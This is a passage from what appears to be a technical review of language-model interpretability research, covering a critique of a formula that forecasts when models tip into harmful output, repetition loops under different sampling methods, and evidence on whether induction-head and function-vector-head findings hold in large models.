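Huo and Johnson first tested six models on three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly forecast whether the switch to bad content would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Adding Pythia-12B brought the total to 19 of 21, the result they reported in July. They did not fit any parameters to the models. A forecast could count as correct even if the formula gave the wrong number of steps.

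Johnson and Huo compare the 19 correct forecasts with random guessing, which would be right half the time. Their February paper provides a tougher baseline for the first 18 cases, because always forecasting an immediate switch is right in 13 of them. Even if the cases were independent, a method with that success rate would get at least 16 of the 18 right about 9 per cent of the time. Huo and Johnson mention this class imbalance in July, and their supplement discusses both the imbalance and the dependence between cases. The 21 cases come from three questions, one set of phrases per question and three families of models, so they provide much less evidence than 21 separate experiments.

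Johnson and Huo's definition of the outcome is also a problem. They forecast an immediate switch if, after one generated token, the text's vector has at least as large a dot product with B as with G, and they record an immediate switch under the same condition. Taken at face value, these definitions make all 13 immediate cases correct automatically. Only the other five cases could test the formula, and it was right in three of them.

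As a separate check on the text's content, Johnson and Huo had the language model Claude label 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and its labels agreed with their own. The sentence labels and the vectors agreed in 16 of the 18 cases on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements arose from negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same tokens as "The Earth is flat". The label "bad" also covered off-topic and degenerate text, which small models often produce for reasons unrelated to competing answers.

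The seven models are old, and six have at most 410 million parameters. They come from the GPT-2 (2019), OPT (2022) and Pythia (2023) families, and all are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Johnson and Huo regard the lack of safety training as an advantage, because it shows that tipping can occur without such training. But the test cannot show whether the formula works for a model trained to keep good and bad answers apart. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this training could remove the conditions for tipping on particular prompts.

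Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be bad if a larger share of the earlier turns had been bad (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's message just before it was bad (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made no clear difference. They argue that only their theory predicts this ordering.

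Differences between conversations could produce the same pattern, because a conversation that has been harmful so far probably has a topic or a user that makes further harm likely, whatever happens inside the model. Johnson and Huo note that the analysis used message labels and did not test the geometry of hidden states. They also describe the result as confirming a prediction from an April 2025 paper, but the main text of that paper covers a single response and does not discuss conversation history.

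### Random sampling and repetition loops

Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Johnson and Huo expected this to add noise but probably leave the overall transition unchanged. In the worked example, the transition survives only if the randomness is slight. The amount of randomness depends on the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.01, the first B typically appears after about 20 Gs. At a temperature of 1, B has a 31 per cent chance of being the first token and a 74 per cent chance of appearing among the first three, and the output can return to G afterwards.

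In real models, raising the temperature does not always cause gradual blurring. Johnson and Huo asked Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, a question about a flat Earth at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.1. As the temperature rose, the output became more varied, then got stuck in repetition at around 0.3 to 0.4, and became noisy at higher temperatures. They consider this consistent with a noisy version of their theory, but with only one prompt, it could also be variation between runs.

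The sampling method can determine whether a model can leave a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated a passage up to 200 times in the input and measured the probability of each token that would continue it. Suppose a loop has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. If it samples from the whole vocabulary, the loop has a 13 per cent chance ($0.99^{200}$) of continuing for 20 more repetitions. Top-p sampling at 0.9 uses only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 90 per cent. The looping token alone meets that threshold at every step, so the loop never ends.

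Under top-p sampling, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages Chen and Wang tested were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions. None were locked when the models sampled from the whole vocabulary. Besides adding noise, a common sampling method can therefore make it impossible for a model to leave a loop.

Penalties on repetition help only if they grow large enough. DRY, a widely used penalty, increases with the length of the repeated passage but resets its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which are common in lists and structured data. All 199 loops that persisted despite DRY in free generation had at most seven tokens between such marks. When Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, loops in 1,800 structured outputs fell from 167 to 34.

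The tipping formula also doesn't match how real models respond to repetition. In the formula, a run of good tokens makes the next good token less likely. Language models usually do the opposite, which *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls self-reinforcement. It found that sentences become more likely the more often they have occurred, especially if they were likely to begin with. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The single head shows self-reinforcement once it has switched to B, but not during the run of Gs that leads to the switch. According to *Penalty Decoding* (2023), self-reinforcement is strong under greedy decoding and weaker with random sampling.

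A loop can also build up gradually. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found that, in models that listen and speak at the same time, the word that came to dominate the output was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. Such a rise could serve as a warning without access to the model's hidden states.

Models with similar architectures also differ in how often they end up repeating a single token. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43 per cent of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5 per cent, although both are transformers trained on the same text collection. These results do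 not carry over directly to ordinary generation, because in four of six models such endpoints disappeared when the model could see the last 16 tokens.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew and their instruction-tuning data improved, but have returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. It suggests that training examples full of backtracking and rechecking make these models prone to loops. The single-head model cannot represent this effect of training, because its vectors are fixed and it does not describe how training produced them.

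## Whether attention-head findings hold in large language models

Johnson and Huo's formula describes one attention head with weights that nobody trained. Induction heads allow a better test of whether findings from minimal models hold in large ones, because researchers have looked for them in trained models ranging from two layers to a commercial chatbot. "Hold" can mean four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

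1. The same circuit exists in a large model.
2. It forms at the point in training that smaller models predict.
3. It does the same work, so removing it takes away the same ability.
4. The small model's equations give the right numbers for the large one.

A large model might form induction heads at exactly the point in training that minimal models predict, and still rely on other heads to learn from the examples in a prompt.

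### Finding the circuit

Induction heads exist in larger models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined all 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google released in 2024. The strongest induction head scored 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. The same head was nearly inactive on ordinary web text, as one would expect of a mechanism that only repetition triggers.

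The circuit also needs previous-token heads to supply the keys. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this by disabling eight or nine such heads in each of three open models. In Pythia 1B (2023), accuracy on an artificial induction task fell from 4.05 per cent to zero, whereas it was 4.40 per cent when randomly chosen heads were disabled. The result is less clear for OLMoE (2024, 7 billion parameters), where accuracy fell from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent, but disabling random heads also lowered it to 1.3 per cent. Accuracy was low even in the intact models, so these figures depend on few correct answers.

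In larger models, induction behaviour builds up over many layers. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, studied Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B (2024) and GPT-2-XL (2019, about 1.6 billion parameters). Luick gave each model 64 random tokens twice in a row, shrank the vector of one token by 5 per cent and measured which later positions changed. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest effect was on the second copy of the same token. It then moved, mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26, to the position just before that copy, where the model has to predict the token. Attention and feed-forward layers contributed almost equally to the final signal, although the textbook induction circuit uses only attention.

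Luick used only random tokens, which can reveal only literal copying. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 commercial model from Anthropic, processes ordinary text, and found induction heads throughout its layers. Many of those in early layers copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between opposites. In one poem, where a line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", a head at "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely.

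This head matches a vowel sound instead of a token, but once it finds its target, it copies the way a head in a two-layer model does. A score that counts only exact repetitions misses such heads, so it may underestimate how many a large model has.

Newer architectures can keep the circuit's function while changing its parts. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which alternate ordinary attention with layers that need less computation because they keep a running summary or look back only a short distance. These layers perform the function of the previous-token head. When Cheng and colleagues disrupted the information about the preceding token before it reached an attention layer in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid released in 2026, the correct token's lead over a distractor fell by 1.44. Restoring only the attention layer's key at the position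 to copy from recovered 98.3 per cent of that drop.

Another design, multi-head latent attention, saves memory by compressing keys and values into one smaller vector. In one such model with 192 heads, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads, all in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several layers. The paper suggests that the shared compression concentrates the heads in one layer, but this is a hypothesis about one model.

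### When the heads form

Timing is easier to check than function, because the formation of induction heads leaves a clear mark in their attention. Aoyama and colleagues trained 29 models with 50 to 350 million parameters in which the heads formed, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. For each model, they located the point at which the best induction score begins its steep rise. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each training step and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of tokens the model has seen by then is approximately

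$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Dividing by $BC$ gives the number of steps:

| Sequences per step, $B$ | Tokens per sequence, $C$ | Tokens seen | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 820 million | 390 |

The second row covers the Pythia models. Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens.

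The formula's predicted token counts have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the counts for the rest, it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance.

Model size had no detectable effect on the number of steps needed (p = 0.966). The confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26 per cent fewer steps to 33 per cent more, so a moderate effect remains possible. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch size and sequence length, so the formula's dependence on those two settings comes from smaller models.

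Induction heads form abruptly during training, not as model size increases. If Pythia models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters both form them after roughly 820 million tokens, both will have them when training ends at 300 billion tokens, and a plot of the finished models' induction scores against size would show no jump. The formation of induction heads is the abrupt change with the clearest mechanism, but it does not support the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

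### How much repetition the heads need

The heads form only if the training text repeats itself in a useful way. Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens at which a token A returns after an earlier "A B". Reliability is the probability that B then follows again. They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary at

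$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If such returns make up 1 per cent of tokens, B must follow about 89 per cent of the time. If they make up 10 per cent, B must follow 37 per cent of the time, and if they make up 50 per cent, 20 per cent of the time.

The total number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether the heads form. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not when the two values were swapped, although 5 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

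Repetition was also not enough when each word in the underlying text was independent of the one before. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head developed the full attention pattern, although other measures showed partial copying. Close to the boundary, having word frequencies that followed Zipf's law and words that fell into categories helped, similar to the effect of skewed frequencies in Chan and colleagues' image experiments. Aoyama and colleagues tested these conditions only in a two-layer model with 50 million parameters.

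### Two measures with opposite answers

Whether induction heads play the same role in large models depends on how in-context learning is defined. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

To find function-vector heads, researchers took prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

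The study covered twelve models: seven from the Pythia family (2023, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four from the GPT-2 family (2019, 117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 (2023, 7 billion). It used 26 of its 45 tasks to identify function-vector heads and the other 19 to measure few-shot accuracy. The ablations replaced the output of 1 to 20 per cent of the heads with an average over the tasks.

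In the simplest version of the test, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it the most, and the difference between the two types grew with model size. But the two types are hard to separate. In seven of the models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score, although no head was in the top 2 per cent on both.

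Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had similar effects.

Measuring how much the loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, as Olsson and colleagues had done, gave a different answer. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

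The two measures can disagree because they reward different things. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and then gives "fast", the right answer is "slow", which literal copying cannot produce because the word isn't in the prompt. But in a long article, names and phrases recur, so a head that copies them becomes more useful as the text goes on.

The second measure can also miss damage because it is the difference between two losses. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. If removing some heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the model is much worse, but the difference is still 0.4. If removing other heads adds 0.3 only at the 500th token, the difference shrinks to 0.1.

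*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* removed 9 per cent of the heads from models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the loss at each position in the text. Removing function-vector heads increased the loss early in the text, and the effect then levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position.

The comparison of few-shot accuracy favours function-vector heads because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The results for small models are also hard to reconcile with earlier ablations. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the fall in loss no more than removing random heads.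 In the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads accounted for almost all of that fall. The two studies used different models and ablation methods.

### Heads that change their function

Some function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which later declined, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

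Step 1,000 is later than the 390 steps that Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives for Pythia. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since their formula marks the start of the rise. Eight checkpoints also show only roughly when a change happens.

Induction heads and function-vector heads also develop at different speeds. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off, while function-vector scores increase gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when the induction heads appear and keeps improving afterwards. So in the larger models, the mechanism that matters more for few-shot accuracy forms gradually.

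Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the change. The first is that induction heads may be a simpler early version that makes the other mechanism easier to learn, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads may combine induction with another function, so their induction scores fall as they take on the added function. This does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour harms performance so much. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

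### Later work on the division of labour

Experiments from October 2026 confirm the main result but show that it depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a conventional model with 36 layers. Another started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third applied one block of layers twice in each pass.

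In all three models (conventional, grown and looped), removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the fall in loss. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, this hurt the grown and looped models more than the conventional one on both measures.

The grown model also provides an unusually direct link between a small transformer and a large one. Its twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve descend from only two. Those two heads already showed strong induction behaviour before the first duplication.

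Removing a whole group of heads can also have a misleadingly small effect, because some heads in the group may counteract others. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a rule from four labelled pairs of numbers and label a fifth pair A or B. Among the heads sensitive to the examples, some supported the right label ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers").

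For one type of rule in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it. Across the three models and two types of rule, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but accuracy was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For the model and rule type described first, it rose from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent.

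Wang did not test induction heads in this way. Their small effect on few-shot accuracy could in principle result from the same kind of cancellation, so Yin and Steinhardt's result shows that induction heads have little net effect as a group, but does not show that the individual heads have no effect.

Other heads fit neither category. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used prompts in which every sum is one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3. The model has to infer the extra step of adding one and apply it to a new sum. The heads responsible form a circuit with the same structure as the induction circuit, but pass on a piece of the function "add one" instead of a token. The paper found signs of the same mechanism in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B (both 2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). These heads did not overlap with the function-vector heads. The structure of the minimal circuit may therefore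 be useful for more than copying tokens.

### Grafting a circuit into an untrained model

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model an induction circuit, rather than disabling heads in a trained one, and measured how much the circuit helped the model learn English. Their model had 127 million parameters, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

Researchers trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then discarded its tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix and trained the rest on different English text. After 10 million words of this second training, the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) was 45 per cent lower than that of a model trained from random weights. Because the discarded parts were the ones tied to particular tokens, the advantage had to come from the layers between the embeddings and the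 output matrix.

To find its source, they copied parts of the donor into a random model and trained it on 30 million words:

| Parts installed in the random model | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |

When they instead replaced the first layer and the six circuit heads in the donor with random weights, only 6 per cent of the advantage remained.

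Fittschen and colleagues took the hand-built circuit's design and a few statistics from measurements on the donor, but they used none of the donor's weights, so the circuit could not carry over any knowledge of English. Its induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. Its success is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the circuit's function.

The working circuit has more parts than the textbook version. A previous-token head must attend by position, regardless of the tokens, so it needs queries and keys that hardly vary from token to token. In the donor, the first layer's feed-forward network makes this possible by adding nearly the same vector at every position. Removing that network's output reduced one head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing the output with its average brought attention back to 1.00. The attention-only models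 of Elhage and colleagues had no feed-forward layer to do this.

The advantage was largest while only the model with the donor's layers had induction heads, and most of it disappeared once the randomly initialised model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words into training. After 300 million words it was 0.8 per cent, too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. A donor that was trained on sequences of brackets and had formed no induction heads still gave an advantage of 3 per cent at that point.

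These runs also allow an independent check of Aoyama and colleagues' timing formula. Fittschen and colleagues trained on eight sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula gives 39 million tokens. At 1.41 tokens per word, that is about 27 million words, which is within the observed range. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different architectures and tokenizers.

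Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, not few-shot learning, and tested only one model size. Their results support the narrower conclusion that an induction circuit makes the early stages of learning a language much faster, though a model that has to form the circuit during training soon catches up.

### Whether the equations carry over

Numerical agreement between minimal models and large language models has the weakest support. The equations of Zucchet and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues both predict that longer sequences delay learning. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where induction heads formed in about 35 per cent fewer steps when the sequence length was doubled.

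They explain the conflict by pointing out that a longer text has several effects. It makes the right token harder to find, which is the effect that the theories isolate. But it also gives the model more tokens per training step and more repeated pairs, and these benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty in ordinary text. The minimal-model calculations use the average gradient over all possible data, so more tokens per step cannot help there. The theories may be right about the difficulty of finding a token and still predict the wrong trend for a language model. A fairer test would vary the distance between repeated pairs while keeping their number and the tokens per step fixed.

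The comparisons with BERT, with early Pythia and OLMo checkpoints and with arithmetic in language models were only qualitative.

### Practical obstacles in frontier models

Testing the largest models would be easier if researchers saved and shared more checkpoints from early in training. Induction heads form so early that most public checkpoints come too late to show them forming. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only available model family with early enough checkpoints. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

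The problem may be worse for larger training runs. For a hypothetical run with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, the formula gives 2.1 billion tokens, or about 130 steps. This is an extrapolation, because each step would contain eight times as many tokens as any in the fitted data. But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer would have to save checkpoints within the first few hundred steps.

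Closed weights are also a practical obstacle, because only the model's developer can measure its attention or disable its heads. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a developer can do such studies on a commercial model, but outsiders can see only the results and a demonstration with a subset of the heads. Luger and colleagues examined a finished model, so their study does not show when its heads formed.

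Repeated training runs are expensive too, and one run cannot show where a circuit will normally appear. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models whose layers started from the same random weights, but with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers. The induction heads appeared in 12 places, with no overlap between runs.

### Obstacles of principle

Some problems would remain even with full access, because large models do things that minimal models leave out. For example, their many layers give them many ways to compensate for a missing head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads in several models and measured how much of the models' improvement on repeated random text disappeared. The share ranged from 3.6 to 63.7 per cent and was smallest in two of the larger GPT-2 models from 2019, at 4.7 per cent with 345 million parameters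 and 3.6 per cent with 774 million.

Disabling a much larger group of 184 heads in the 774-million-parameter model did eliminate the improvement. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it damaged far more than the induction circuit.

Attention heads can begin to compensate for one another during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a change in the training data affected nearly all heads in the same direction in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. In the model with 160 million parameters, some induction heads became much weaker while others became stronger.

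A single head can also serve several functions. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, joins the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. An experiment limited to line breaks would reveal only one of these three behaviours. Conversely, several heads may share one function. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues began looking for this in language models, partly because a toy model had shown it was possible. If such sharing is common, examining heads one at a time will not reveal the shared functions.

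In deeper layers, tokens no longer reliably show what a head responds to. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that word. The later head used this information in its keys, just as an induction head uses what a previous-token head supplies. The principle from the two-layer model still applied, but the researchers could not have recognised it from the attention pattern alone.

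Feed-forward layers raise a similar difficulty. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the top induction head in eight small open models and, separately, the feed-forward network in the same layer. Disabling the network affected copying about as much as disabling the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the network. Attention-only models cannot predict this dependence. But disabling a feed-forward network also changes the input to every later layer, so it may disrupt copying even if the network is not a specific part of the circuit.

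Reinforcement learning after pretraining has no counterpart in the minimal models discussed here. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), fine-tuning on worked examples steadily adds attention heads that support reasoning, while a common form of reinforcement learning adds and removes them as training proceeds.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found more continuity in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and an empty reasoning section in the prompt is the signal to leave it out. Before reinforcement learning, only five to seven heads in each model gave that section at least 10 per cent of their attention. Reinforcement learning changed the models' behaviour through these same heads.

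Existing heads may therefore remain useful for understanding a model after reinforcement learning, even if their effects change. The equations for minimal models do not describe such changes, because they assume a fixed source of training data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so each change in its weights also changes the data for the next step.
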